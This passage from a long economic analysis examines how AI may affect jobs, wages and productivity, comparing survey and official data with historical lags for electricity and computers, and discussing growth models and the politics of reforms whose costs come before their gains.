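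Some neighbors come out ahead. Gradient Flow reports that Microsoft was expected to pay about $19.6 million in property taxes for 2026 in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, a village of around 28,000 people, or about $700 per resident. A large project also provides around 500 well-paid construction jobs for two to six years, though few permanent ones. The tax money goes to one village, but a utility can spread higher rates over a much wider area, so a household just outside the village can pay those rates without sharing in the tax revenue.

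The manufacturer Foxconn received substantial public support in Mount Pleasant and promised 13,000 jobs there, but created closer to 1,000. If demand for AI falls short, a town could be left with roads and power equipment it has no use for.

### Losses that exist only in forecasts

The most frightening figures are projections. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic described how the American job market might change under three levels of disruption, and that one in five white-collar jobs could disappear within four years. That share of the 31.9 million white-collar jobs in the Burning Glass count would be more than 6 million, four times the shortfall the institute reports today.

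Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Workforce in motion*, a report for the consulting firm McKinsey, that about 11 million American workers may have to leave declining occupations over the next decade. The estimate ranges from 6 million to 16 million, depending on how fast employers automate. They expect the economy to create more jobs than automation replaces, but only about one in seven of the workers who have to move could do so with little or no retraining.

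Anthropic sells the AI systems that would displace workers and McKinsey sells advice on adapting to them, so both have a commercial interest in their forecasts. The costs that researchers have documented so far fall mainly on people in their early twenties, many of them graduates. McKinsey, however, expects more than 70 percent of the decline in employment to be in the lower-paid two-fifths of jobs, mostly in office support, retail and transportation. If McKinsey is right, the heavier losses will fall on older and poorer workers, who have less time to recover.

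## What AI has added to productivity so far

In 2026 some economists argued that AI had started to raise productivity. The evidence for this is good for single tasks but weaker for firms and whole economies. Some workers do particular tasks much faster with AI, while firms report small gains overall. National productivity has grown faster since 2022, but the improvement began before most firms were using much AI.

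### From a faster task to a more productive firm

Several research teams have compared workers who have an AI tool with similar workers who don't. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) cites three field experiments with software developers among the studies that found sizable gains in particular jobs.

Companies' own figures are consistent with this. Ronnie Walker, an economist at Goldman Sachs, reviewed what managers of large American companies said about AI when announcing their results for the last quarter of 2025. Where companies had measured AI's effect on a specific task, the median gain was about 30 percent, mainly in customer support and software development (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*).

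The 30 percent figure probably overstates the typical gain. Only 10 percent of S&P 500 management teams quantified AI's effect on any task, and just 1 percent quantified its effect on earnings. Companies whose AI projects failed had little reason to mention them.

A 30 percent productivity gain on one task can add very little to a firm's overall productivity. Suppose a software company has 100 employees, and 30 of them are developers who spend 40 percent of their time writing code, the equivalent of 12 full-time workers. If AI lets them write 30 percent more code per hour, the same code would take about 9.2 full-time workers, saving the company 2.8 percent of its total hours.

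What the company gains from those hours depends on how it uses them. Developers may spend them checking the AI's code, or the extra code may sit waiting for testers who work no faster. Customers may not want more software. Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School who has followed several firms' AI projects, thinks the gains are real but take hard work and a lot of money to achieve.

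The national effect is smaller still. In early 2026, fewer than 20 percent of American workplaces used AI for any business function. If firms employing a fifth of the country's workers all did as well as the software company and wasted none of the time they saved, output per hour across the economy would get a one-time increase of just under 0.6 percent.

### What financial executives report

Near the end of 2025, Baslandze and colleagues surveyed 734 financial executives, through Duke University and the Federal Reserve Banks of Atlanta and Richmond. They asked how much AI had changed each firm's revenue and employment that year, and what change the executives expected in 2026. Productivity here is revenue per worker:

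AI's effect on productivity = AI's effect on revenue − AI's effect on employment (all in percent)

A firm that credits AI with 1.5 percent more revenue and 0.3 percent fewer employees has a productivity gain of 1.8 percent. The average gain was 0.6 percent in 2025, and executives expected 1.8 percent in 2026, with more than 2 percent in finance and high-skill services.

These averages are rough because executives chose from ranges, and the researchers counted a range such as "1 to 5 percent" as 3 percent. The average for revenue would also have been 0.6 percent if one firm in five had chosen that range and the rest had reported no change. Baslandze and colleagues got similar results when they converted the ranges into numbers in other ways, but a gain of 1 percent and a gain of 4 percent were still recorded as the same answer.

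The executives' direct estimates of AI's effect on output per worker were consistently higher than their revenue figures implied. The gain they estimated for 2025 was about as large as the one their revenue forecasts implied for 2026. Baslandze and colleagues take this as a sign that sales rise later than productivity, because staff finish tasks sooner but also spend time experimenting and learning. They compare this delay to the Solow paradox.

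Optimism could produce the same pattern, as they acknowledge, and so could competition. If every accounting firm prepares tax returns faster, the firms may all cut their fees, and revenue per worker will hardly change. The clients would gain, but a measure based on revenue would miss it. The revenue figures for 2026 will help separate these explanations, because revenue should catch up only if the gains are delayed.

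The typical firm made these gains without buying much equipment. Baslandze and colleagues separated the effect of extra capital from TFP, much as BLS does for the whole economy, but measured output by revenue. Capital accounted for about 15 percent of the expected gain. If capital's share of income is 30 percent, the standard figure for the whole economy, a 1.8 percent gain means capital per worker rose by only about 0.9 percent. In the computer boom of the 1990s, capital contributed roughly as much as TFP did.

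Most firms rent AI, and the few technology companies that run the data centers own the expensive equipment. Small firms spend about 65 percent of their AI budgets on subscriptions, services and training, and large firms about 54 percent. Renting should help AI spread quickly, since a firm can start using it without raising money for new machines.

The low cost also casts doubt on the size of the gains. Small firms planned to spend a median of $357 per employee on AI in 2026 and expected a median productivity gain of 1.6 percent. For a firm with revenue of $200,000 per employee, that gain is worth about $3,200, or nine times the cost. A few firms may get that return, but if it were typical, the firms that still hesitate would be passing up a very large return. Firms are probably overestimating the gain or leaving much of the real cost out of their budgets, such as the hours that staff spend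 learning.

Productivity gains were largest at firms that adopted AI to develop products or reach customers. In 2025, each motive was associated with a gain about 0.8 percentage points higher than at other firms in the same sector. Adopting AI to cut costs had no clear link to productivity. The executives expected AI to reduce total employment by less than 0.4 percent in 2026. Baslandze and colleagues consider this consistent with other recent research, including *Firm Data on AI*, a 2026 study of several countries by Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and others.

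Gains of this kind are good for workers at the firms that achieve them, because the firms grow without cutting staff. But the national gain may be smaller if the firms are mostly taking customers from each other, as some economists once suspected was happening with computers. This is less of a concern for product development, since a better product benefits its buyers even if a competitor loses the sale.

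### Factories that did worse before they did better

Census data on manufacturers contain signs of an early loss from adopting AI, though the executives' answers do not. Kristina McElheran of the University of Toronto and three co-authors, including Brynjolfsson, used two surveys of tens of thousands of American manufacturing firms, covering 2017 and 2021. MIT Sloan's *The ‘productivity paradox’ of AI adoption in manufacturing firms* summarizes the results. These firms used AI for tasks such as predicting machine failures, checking quality and forecasting demand.

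Productivity at firms that adopted AI fell by 1.33 percentage points, after adjusting for size, age, equipment and other characteristics. This comparison probably understates the loss, because the firms that expected to gain most from AI adopted it first, and they may have been doing well anyway. Correcting for this raised the estimated short-run loss to about 60 percentage points. Few manufacturers could survive a loss that large, so the safer conclusion is only that the true loss was larger than 1.33 points.

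Over the four years between the surveys, the adopters recovered and tended to overtake other firms in productivity and market share. The gains were largest at firms that had already digitized their operations, since they had past data for an AI system to learn from. Four years is much shorter than the eight that Goldman's Peng estimated for computers. However, the average leaves out firms that closed before 2021, so it may overstate AI's benefits.

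Older firms lost the most productivity after adopting AI. They tended to drop practices that had kept production on track, such as monitoring performance indicators and setting targets, and according to McElheran this accounted for nearly a third of their losses. Owners of old steam-powered mills also had more to lose than newcomers from switching to electricity, though the obstacle for them was a building they had already paid for rather than their routines.

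This study covers pre-ChatGPT AI that firms had to connect to their machinery and data. A chatbot subscription disrupts a factory much less, which may be why the executives surveyed in 2025 reported no early loss and only small gains.

The recovery has barely shown up in manufacturing as a whole. The sector's output per hour has grown 0.5 percent a year since late 2019, according to BLS, compared with 0.1 percent in the previous business cycle and an average of 2.1 percent since 1987. In the third quarter of 2026 it grew at an annual rate of 0.3 percent.

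### The national figures

Output per hour at American nonfarm businesses rose 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. In that quarter it grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent, or about 0.9 percent over the three months, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026).

Single quarters are a poor guide, as the recent figures show.

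| Quarter | Growth in output per hour, annual rate |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2025 | 5.2% |
| Fourth quarter 2025 | 1.8% |
| First quarter 2026 | 0.8% |
| Second quarter 2026 | 1.4% |
| Third quarter 2026 | 3.6% |

An observer could have concluded in July 2026 that the productivity boom was over, and in November that it was just beginning. The two figures for 2025 are those BLS published in early 2026, and statisticians keep revising such figures for years.

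Revisions to productivity data are large compared with the change that economists are trying to explain. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimates of hours worked for six consecutive quarters but did not change its output estimates. This raised estimated productivity growth since late 2019 from an average of 2.0 percent a year to 2.2 percent. The average has since fallen to 2.1 percent, compared with 1.5 percent in the previous business cycle.

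### Whether the payoff has begun

In a February 2026 article for the Financial Times, Brynjolfsson made the best-known case that the payoff has begun. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) sets out his argument. BLS had just cut its estimate of the jobs American employers added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while forecasters thought GDP had grown at an annual rate of 3.7 percent in the last quarter of the year. If output was rising that fast with hardly any more workers, productivity must have been rising too. Brynjolfsson estimated that it grew about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double the average of the previous decade, and concluded that the economy was entering the "harvest phase" of the J-curve.

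Official productivity growth was lower, at 2.1 percent for 2025 on an annual average, or 2.5 percent from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025, according to a BLS release reproduced in Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4*. Business output grew at an annual rate of only 1.5 percent in the last quarter, far below the 3.7 percent that forecasters had expected for GDP. The jobs revision removed 403,000 jobs from a total of about 160 million, which adds only about a quarter of a percentage point to growth in output per worker.

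Brynjolfsson said that confirming the trend would take several more periods of sustained growth. In the three quarters since then, productivity has grown at an average annual rate of about 1.9 percent. That is faster than in the 2010s but slower than in 2025, so the trend is not yet confirmed by his standard.

The J-curve also makes the claim hard to test, because someone who already believes in it can fit almost any figure to it. Weak official figures early on don't count against AI, and strong ones in the harvest phase may be partly an accounting effect.

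Ma also quotes Stephen Brown of the research firm Capital Economics, who thought AI was already making a large contribution to productivity because output in the information and communications technology industries had risen while employment in them fell. These industries use AI heavily, but they also sell AI and the computing power it needs, so their output per worker could rise simply because other companies are buying so much from them. Robert Gordon similarly argued in 2000 that the computer boom was mostly a boom in making computers.

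Syverson, who developed the J-curve with Brynjolfsson and Rock, was more cautious in the August 2026 essay for the Economic Innovation Group. Output per hour grew about 1.5 percent a year in the 2010s and about 2.2 percent a year from the middle of 2022, after the pandemic's distortions faded. If the faster growth lasted ten years, GDP per person would be 7 percent higher than otherwise. Syverson added that total factor productivity followed the same pattern, so building data centers cannot be the whole explanation.

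The timing makes it unlikely that AI alone started the acceleration. In mid-2022, ChatGPT did not yet exist and spending on AI was small compared with the economy. More people had changed jobs and started businesses during the pandemic, and both can raise productivity by moving workers to better-run firms. AI may have contributed later. By 2025, investment in it was large enough to stand out in the national totals.

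Syverson also compared the share of firms in each industry that had adopted AI by 2025 with the change in that industry's contribution to national productivity growth from 2007–2019 to 2019–2025. Industries that used more AI tended to speed up more, but the link was weak enough to be chance. Retail was the main exception, with little AI and a large acceleration. Without retail, the link is more than twice as strong and much less likely to be chance, though Syverson warns that leaving it out puts the analysis on "thin statistical ice".

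Any explanation of the national acceleration in productivity has to include retail, a large industry that sped up without much AI. Leaving retail out makes more sense for judging whether AI helps the industries that use it. Even then, half of the later period came before ChatGPT, so the comparison mixes AI's effect with the pandemic's.

Executives in the survey credited AI with 0.6 percentage points of productivity growth in 2025. Subtracting that from official growth of 2.1 percent leaves 1.5 percent, the same as in the 2010s, so by this rough estimate AI could account for all of the extra growth in 2025. But growth had already sped up by 2023, when few firms used AI for much. Whatever caused that earlier increase would have had to fade just as AI began to raise growth, which is possible but would be quite a coincidence.

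The same calculation for 2026 is much harder to believe. If AI added 1.8 percent, everything else added only 0.3 percent over the year to the third quarter. More likely, some of the expected gains hadn't arrived by September, or firms won much of the extra revenue from one another. In March, Goldman's Walker likewise found no meaningful relationship between AI adoption and productivity across the economy, according to Lichtenberg.

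Some of the recent growth in output comes from making and installing AI tools, and it would stop if that construction stopped. Research at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, cited by Baslandze and colleagues, found that AI investment added at least as much to GDP growth in 2025 as information technology did during the dot-com boom. Goldman expected the net addition in 2026 to be only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points, because American companies import so much of the equipment.

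### Productivity up, unemployment low

If AI explains even part of the faster growth, its productivity lag would be only three or four years from the release of ChatGPT, compared with about forty years for electricity and about fifteen for the personal computer. As with electricity, the length of the lag depends on the starting date. Manufacturers were already using AI in 2017, and a lag measured from that year would be at least eight years, which makes AI look less exceptional.

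Unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, and productivity was growing at about 2 percent a year. This is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the timing claim, in which AI puts many people out of work years before it makes the economy more productive. Past general-purpose technologies raised annual productivity growth by 1 to 1.5 percentage points for a decade or two, and Syverson notes that the economy easily absorbed the effect on total employment. The recent acceleration of 0.7 points is smaller. Syverson is less sure the economy could absorb the effect of growth of 5 to 10 percent a year, which some of AI's boosters expect and no whole economy has yet seen.

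Productivity and unemployment may both look good for a reason unrelated to AI. Matthew Martin, an economist at Oxford Economics, told Marketplace that the labor force is growing slowly, which holds down total hours worked. When demand is strong and there are few new workers to hire, firms get more out of the staff they have, so output per hour rises and unemployment stays low.

Some of the costs and measured gains may also come from the same event. If an insurance company stops hiring trainees because AI can process simple claims, and its output stays the same, its output per hour would rise at once, and so would the number of young people looking for other work. The productivity statistics would show no delay, but the gain would go to the company, and the wait for broad benefits would only be starting.

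Pay is the better sign of broad benefits. Wages and salaries in private industry fell 0.6 percent after inflation over the year to September, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Cost Index* (2026). Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of national income that quarter, and that 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

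American wages lagged in the year to the second quarter of 2026 because labor's share of output dropped by about 3 percent. Relative prices, which Crafts blamed for the lag in early British wages, don't explain the American lag. The prices that American businesses charged rose faster than consumer prices, which should have helped workers keep up. Over the same year, profits per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose 17.8 percent.

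AI may not be the cause of the fall in labor's share of income or the rapid rise in profits per unit. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reported that Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, said in a November speech that the long decline in labor's share began in 2001. Profits per unit last rose this fast at the end of 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release.

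## How long the gap could last for AI

Adding the historical lags to the year AI became a commercial product gives a rough estimate of how long its disruptive costs could precede its broad benefits. Lichtenberg did this with Elsie Peng's estimates for computers, starting from ChatGPT's release in 2022. Clear productivity gains would then arrive around 2030 at the earliest and peak around 2034. The table extends the calculation to the other cases and repeats it with 2012 as the starting year, when a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin and technology companies began investing heavily in the method behind today's AI.

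| Historical lag | Years | Counted from 2022 | Counted from 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers: clear gains in industries that invested | 8 | 2030 | 2020 |
| Computers: largest gains in those industries | 12 | 2034 | 2024 |
| Personal computer to the national productivity boom | 15 | 2037 | 2027 |
| First power stations to the factory surge | 40 | 2062 | 2052 |
| Flat wages in industrial Britain | 30 to 60 | 2052 to 2082 | 2042 to 2072 |

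The choice of starting year matters most in the top rows. If the count starts in 2012, AI's gains should have been clear by 2020 and largest in 2024, but productivity grew slowly throughout the 2010s. Either 2012 is the wrong start or AI is taking longer to raise productivity than computers did. The historical lags depend just as much on the starting point. Computing's lag grows to more than forty years if it starts with mainframes, and electricity's shrinks to about 25 if it starts with alternating current.

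Peng also measures the delay from when an industry invests, not from when a product goes on sale, and few American workplaces were using AI by early 2026. An industry that began to invest seriously in 2025 would see clear gains in 2033 and the largest ones in 2037.

The last row measures a period of stagnant wages rather than a productivity lag, so adding it to 2022 assumes that AI was already raising output per worker that year. It makes more sense to add a wage lag to the date when productivity rises. The wage lag was about four years in Britain on Crafts's figures and 22 on Allen's, and close to zero for electricity. The next table combines these wage lags with the productivity lags. The figures in parentheses are the years of waiting if the first losses date from 2023.

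| Productivity lag | No wage lag | Wage lag of 4 years | Wage lag of 22 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 2030 (7) | 2034 (11) | 2052 (29) |
| 15 years | 2037 (14) | 2041 (18) | 2059 (36) |
| 40 years | 2062 (39) | 2066 (43) | 2084 (61) |

A range of 7 to 61 years is too wide to be a useful forecast. But if AI resembles computing, the length of the wait depends less on when the productivity boom arrives than on what happens to pay afterwards. Using the personal computer's fifteen years instead of Peng's eight adds seven years to the wait, while using Allen's view of British wages instead of Crafts's adds eighteen.

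### Why the dates have no odds attached

If the productivity lags of general-purpose technologies were random draws from one distribution, AI's lag would be equally likely to hold any rank from shortest to longest among the lags of steam, electricity, computing and AI. Even in this ideal case, there would be a 50 percent chance that AI's lag falls outside the range of the other three.

Historians study these three technologies because they transformed the economy, so these cases are not a representative sample. In the 1950s, some promoters of nuclear power expected it to make electricity nearly free, but it never did. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, point out that the effect of some innovations fades once their market is saturated. Leaving out the disappointments makes a large payoff look more certain than it is. Economists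 may also write most about technologies with a puzzling delay, which would make long lags look more typical than they are.

The lags seem to shrink over time, from about 80 years between Watt's patent and steam's large contribution to growth, to 40 for electricity and 15 for the personal computer. If the pattern continued, AI's lag would be less than ten years. But the trend rests on only three cases, and it disappears if computing's lag is measured from the mainframe.

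Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who is skeptical of large near-term gains, deliberately looked no more than ten years ahead when he estimated AI's effects in 2024, as *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) notes. That restraint seems right, because dates based on an earlier technology show what would follow if AI behaved the same way, but not how likely that is.

### Why the gap could be shorter

Mill owners delayed installing electric motors until their old buildings wore out, but a firm that rents AI by the month has no comparable investment to write off. Brynjolfsson argued in the article Ma reported on that the payoff has already begun. If he is right, all the dates for productivity gains in the first table that are counted from 2022 are too late.

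AI models are also improving quickly. In 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon takes over AI research. The group's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) estimates that real progress has run at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's speed. It also forecasts when an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI.

The method starts from how much AI speeds up a company's programmers. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimates the speedup at 2 times today and assumes that the excess over 1 doubles every five months. He thinks companies could do without human programmers at a speedup of about 20 times. The excess would take about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, to grow from 1 to 19, which would be in 2028. A study by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found a speedup of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR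 thought its figures were too low. Starting from 1.2 lengthens the wait to about 33 months, so the forecast is more sensitive to the assumed doubling time than to today's speedup.

This forecast is for a capability and is conditional on nobody slowing development. Programmers at AI companies also adopt new models unusually quickly, so the date is a poor guide for an insurer or a school district.

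The length of the gap depends more on whether AI can do some of the reorganizing. Electrification had to wait for people to learn the work one plant at a time. *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis 2023) quotes Paul David on the need for "a cadre of experienced factory architects and electrical engineers". A software company could copy an AI system that had learned to redesign claims processing and sell it to every insurer. If that works, the slowest stage of computer adoption, the decade before firms began spending heavily on new ways of working, could be much shorter for AI. But much of what an organization knows is not written down, and firms are reluctant to share sensitive records with AI companies, so the same lessons may have to be learned again inside each firm.

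### The argument over "normal technology"

*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, makes the best-known case for a long delay. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the label doesn't mean AI is unimportant. They argue that researchers must first invent a method, companies must turn it into products, people must adopt them, and organizations and laws must then adjust. Each step can only go so fast, so a sudden advance in the first does not produce a sudden change in the economy. They expect the whole process to take decades.

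Safety testing is one of these limits. Epic, a hospital software company, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly "predicting" sepsis that a doctor had already spotted. Safety also slowed self-driving cars. They improved through a loop similar to that of AlphaZero, a program that got better at chess and other games by playing against itself. AlphaZero took a few hours, but the cars took more than two decades because each round had to be safe enough for real roads.

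In its reply, the AI Futures Project argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious institutions, while the most aggressive users determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital adopts a sepsis tool only after long meetings and an official decision, but 76 percent of doctors in a study the group cites used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without any decision by their hospitals. A chatbot fits into existing work much as a junior colleague does. The group also notes that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the two decades spent on self-driving cars reflect how much data the machines needed, not a fixed limit. It expects AI to begin improving itself within 2 to 10 years and then to help clear the remaining obstacles, including red tape. It concedes that factories face more barriers because they need robots and new equipment.

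Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that making a product available is not the same as diffusion. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users turned to them on a given day. Surveys of doctors' AI use count those who use it to transcribe notes, but only about 12 percent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent in 2023. Their original essay had similarly noted that 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, a faster start than the personal computer's, but most used it so rarely that it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours.

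These figures are old by AI's standards, and models can now carry out much longer tasks on their own. According to an updated version of *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), Acemoglu acknowledged in an October 2026 interview that such agents had arrived faster than he expected, but said firms were still slow to use them in production. So far, the forecasters have been closer to right about capability, and Narayanan and Kapoor about adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their whole argument is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

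Both sides could be right, which would make the gap longer. The fastest adopters largely determine when the first losses occur, because one call center can stop hiring without waiting for other firms, but national productivity depends on the typical firm. If aggressive companies reorganize around AI in 2027 and typical ones in 2037, some workers will wait ten years for the broad gains to begin.

### Sectors that computing left unchanged

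AI may also do little for large parts of the economy, however good it gets. *Heretical thoughts on AI*, a 2023 essay by Dourado, examined four big sectors and concluded that computers and the internet had not eased their main bottlenecks. Local land-use rules drive up the cost of housing. Energy projects wait years for permits and lawsuits. Supersonic flight over the United States had been illegal for fifty years when he wrote. The cost of a clinical trial had risen from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient, which he attributed mostly to dysfunction in the industry. He expected AI to transform the media, but they make up only about 2 percent of world output.

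If a drug takes two years to design and eight to test, an AI that designs it in an afternoon cuts the wait for patients from ten years to eight. Better design could also mean that fewer drugs fail in trials, which would be worth far more than the two years saved, but the trials would still take just as long.

Dourado's list leaves out retail, wholesale and securities trading, where much of the computer boom took place, so it understates what software can do without changes in the law. He also admits to a poor record of predicting technology. In 1998 he watched an online video at about one frame per second and decided that online video would never work. He still thinks he would have been right to say that it would never add much to economic growth.

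### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, turn this kind of argument into a model. They treat the economy as a large number of tasks, all of them necessary. With Yᵢ for the amount of task i and αᵢ for its importance, output is approximately:

Y = (sum of αᵢ × Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.3. When σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so the other tasks limit total output even if one task is done in unlimited amounts.

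Suppose AI could do some tasks in unlimited quantity, and that these tasks account for a share s of GDP. An infinite amount raised to a negative power is zero, so their terms drop out of the sum. They made up a share s of it, so the sum shrinks to 1 − s of its former size. Raising that to the power σ/(σ−1) gives the effect on output:

new GDP ÷ old GDP = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2 percent of American GDP, and Jones and Tonetti estimate that all cognitive work, most of it done at a computer, is about a third.

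| σ | Gain from unlimited software | Gain from unlimited cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

If σ is 0.3, making a third of the economy infinitely productive raises GDP by only 19 percent (Jones and Tonetti give 18). If σ is 0.75, it more than triples GDP. Much of the disagreement about AI and growth is therefore about how easily the things AI can do substitute for the things it can't.

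The formula also keeps the number of people and machines in all other tasks fixed. If everyone whose work AI took over moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the same model would give a gain of about 48 percent instead of 19 percent. More than half of the potential gain would therefore depend on displaced workers finding new work. The 48 percent figure is not from the paper.

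History offers some support for the weak-links view. Charles Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), observes that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Yet American growth stayed near 2 percent a year. Jones and Tonetti estimate that US TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 would have been 87 percent lower if machines had never taken over any task that people still did in 1950. On this view, growth comes mainly from machines spreading to new tasks, and much less from their getting better at old ones. The estimate is rough because they asked ChatGPT which tasks had been automated, a step they call "heroic".

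They then simulate two futures. If machines keep improving at the pace typical of American business, growth in income per person rises from 2 percent to 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would otherwise be. If all machines improve as fast as computers have, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and nears 10 percent by 2040. The fast version starts with 4.2 percent growth, about twice the recent growth in American output per hour, so the slow version fits the present better.

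Critics think the model's slow growth comes from its assumptions. In the version discussed in Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the fastest scenario reaches 13 percent growth by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 percent by then, on the view that automation will happen sooner than Jones assumes. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) largely attributes the disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. The numbers in Jones's paper are marked as preliminary, and both of its scenarios are based on past rates of progress.

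Weak links hold back AI's benefits more than its harms. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of an AI that is superhuman at software engineering, which someone could use to hack the financial system long before the rest of the economy is automated. Kapoor and Narayanan similarly argued in May 2026 that an attacker can skip the slow process of organizational adoption. In a less dramatic case, a translator can lose work as soon as AI translates well enough, while the growth that might create a better job depends on progress in many other tasks.

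### Workers who don't want it

Workers can also slow the process. In an April 2026 survey of 2,400 office workers, 29 percent admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy, according to Lichtenberg. Of those, 30 percent, or about 9 percent of everyone surveyed, said they didn't want AI to take their job. Writer, an AI company, ran the survey with a research firm, and both have a commercial interest in the subject. In another survey, more than half of workers had bypassed their company's AI tools in the previous month and done the work by hand. That could be resistance, or the tools may not have worked well.

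Peng found that companies are buying AI hardware faster than they bought computers at the same stage, but seem to be spending more slowly on reorganization than they did in the 1990s. The second comparison is a little premature, because firms began spending heavily on reorganization around computers more than a decade after the personal computer went on sale, and ChatGPT is only four years old. A survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta implies that companies will spend about $280 billion on AI-related intangible investment in 2026, some of which official statistics may miss.

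### Growth too fast for a gap

All the dates so far are based on the assumption that AI raises productivity about as much as earlier technologies did. Erdil and Besiroglu, in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), considered what would happen if AI did nearly all the work people do now. They judged explosive growth, roughly ten times today's rate, about as likely as not by the end of the century. They thought regulation and a preference for human-made goods were weak obstacles, because the rewards for getting around them would be large.

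Costs and gains could then arrive almost together. In the essay for the Economic Innovation Group, Syverson doubts that the economy could move workers into new jobs fast enough if AI added 5 to 10 percentage points a year to productivity growth. If productivity grew 7 percent a year, Americans would have to buy 7 percent more each year to keep total hours of work from falling, doubling their purchases in about ten years. If purchases grew by only 4 percent, employers would need nearly 3 percent fewer hours, the equivalent of about 4.5 million jobs in the first year.

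In this case, the gap between the first losses and the gains would be short, but the losses would be far larger than any recorded so far. Prices might fall quickly, which would help everyone who still had an income. A 45-year-old accountant would have perhaps two years, instead of fifteen, to find a new career.

### Gains that never become broad

The wage lag might also never end. Competition could cancel out some of the gains. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this in legal services, where AI helps both sides of a lawsuit write more documents and the client is no better off. Other gains could be large but go almost entirely to the owners of machines. In Jones and Tonetti's model, if machines eventually do every task, capital's share of income rises to 100 percent. Wages might still rise in dollars, but they would not keep pace with output. Most households would then depend on cheaper goods, owning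 shares, or governments that tax the owners.

A small change in the assumptions reverses this result. If 3 percent of tasks always need a person, capital's share eventually falls to zero, because machines make everything else so cheap that nearly all income goes to the people doing the remaining work. In the slower of the two simulations, growth follows almost the same path in both cases for the next 75 years, so economists in 2060 could not tell from growth rates whether workers would eventually receive nearly all income or almost none.

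## How voters and workers react when losses come first

If AI follows the personal computer's timetable and pay rises along with output, the broad gains would arrive around 2037, fourteen years and four US presidential elections after the first losses. Since the early 1990s, political economists have studied how people respond to changes that hurt before they help, mostly in countries that were opening to trade or leaving communism.

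### How a majority can reject its own gain

Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, showed that voters can reject a change that would benefit most of them if they are unsure who will gain. This can happen even if all the voters are rational and risk-neutral and know exactly how many people will gain.

In a hypothetical town of 100 voters, 60 work in offices and 40 in trades such as plumbing. A new technology would raise the yearly income of all 40 tradespeople and 20 of the office workers by $2,000, and cut the income of the other 40 office workers by $2,000. The town as a whole would be $40,000 a year richer. If all the voters knew how the technology would affect their own income, they would approve it by 60 votes to 40.

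But the office workers don't know which 20 of them will gain. Each has one chance in three of gaining and two chances in three of losing:

(1/3 × $2,000) − (2/3 × $2,000) = −$667

All 60 vote no, and the technology loses by 60 to 40.

Uncertainty can also help a bad change pass, if most people will lose a little but nearly everyone hopes to be among the few who gain a lot. Once it passes, though, people see how they fared and can repeal it. People who reject a good change never learn what they missed, so over time voters err toward leaving things as they are.

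In Fernandez and Rodrik's full model, the uncertainty comes from retraining. Workers must pay for it before they find out how well the new work suits them. They retrain only if:

chance of switching × (extra pay − average cost of adjusting for those who switch) ≥ cost of retraining

Suppose the new work pays $10,000 more in total, and half the workers would find it worth switching, at an average adjustment cost of $4,000. The expected gain before retraining costs is 0.5 × ($10,000 − $4,000), or $3,000. If retraining costs $3,000, workers expect to do no better by retraining than by staying put. Staying put leaves them slightly worse off than before the reform, because the other sector's goods now cost more. So they all vote against the reform, although someone who could adjust for $1,000 would come out about $6,000 ahead.

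Fernandez and Rodrik cite the trade reforms of Taiwan and South Korea in the early 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s. Businesses opposed each reform beforehand and became its firmest defenders afterwards. This pattern fits the model, but authoritarian governments imposed the reforms, so the cases can't show how voters would have behaved.

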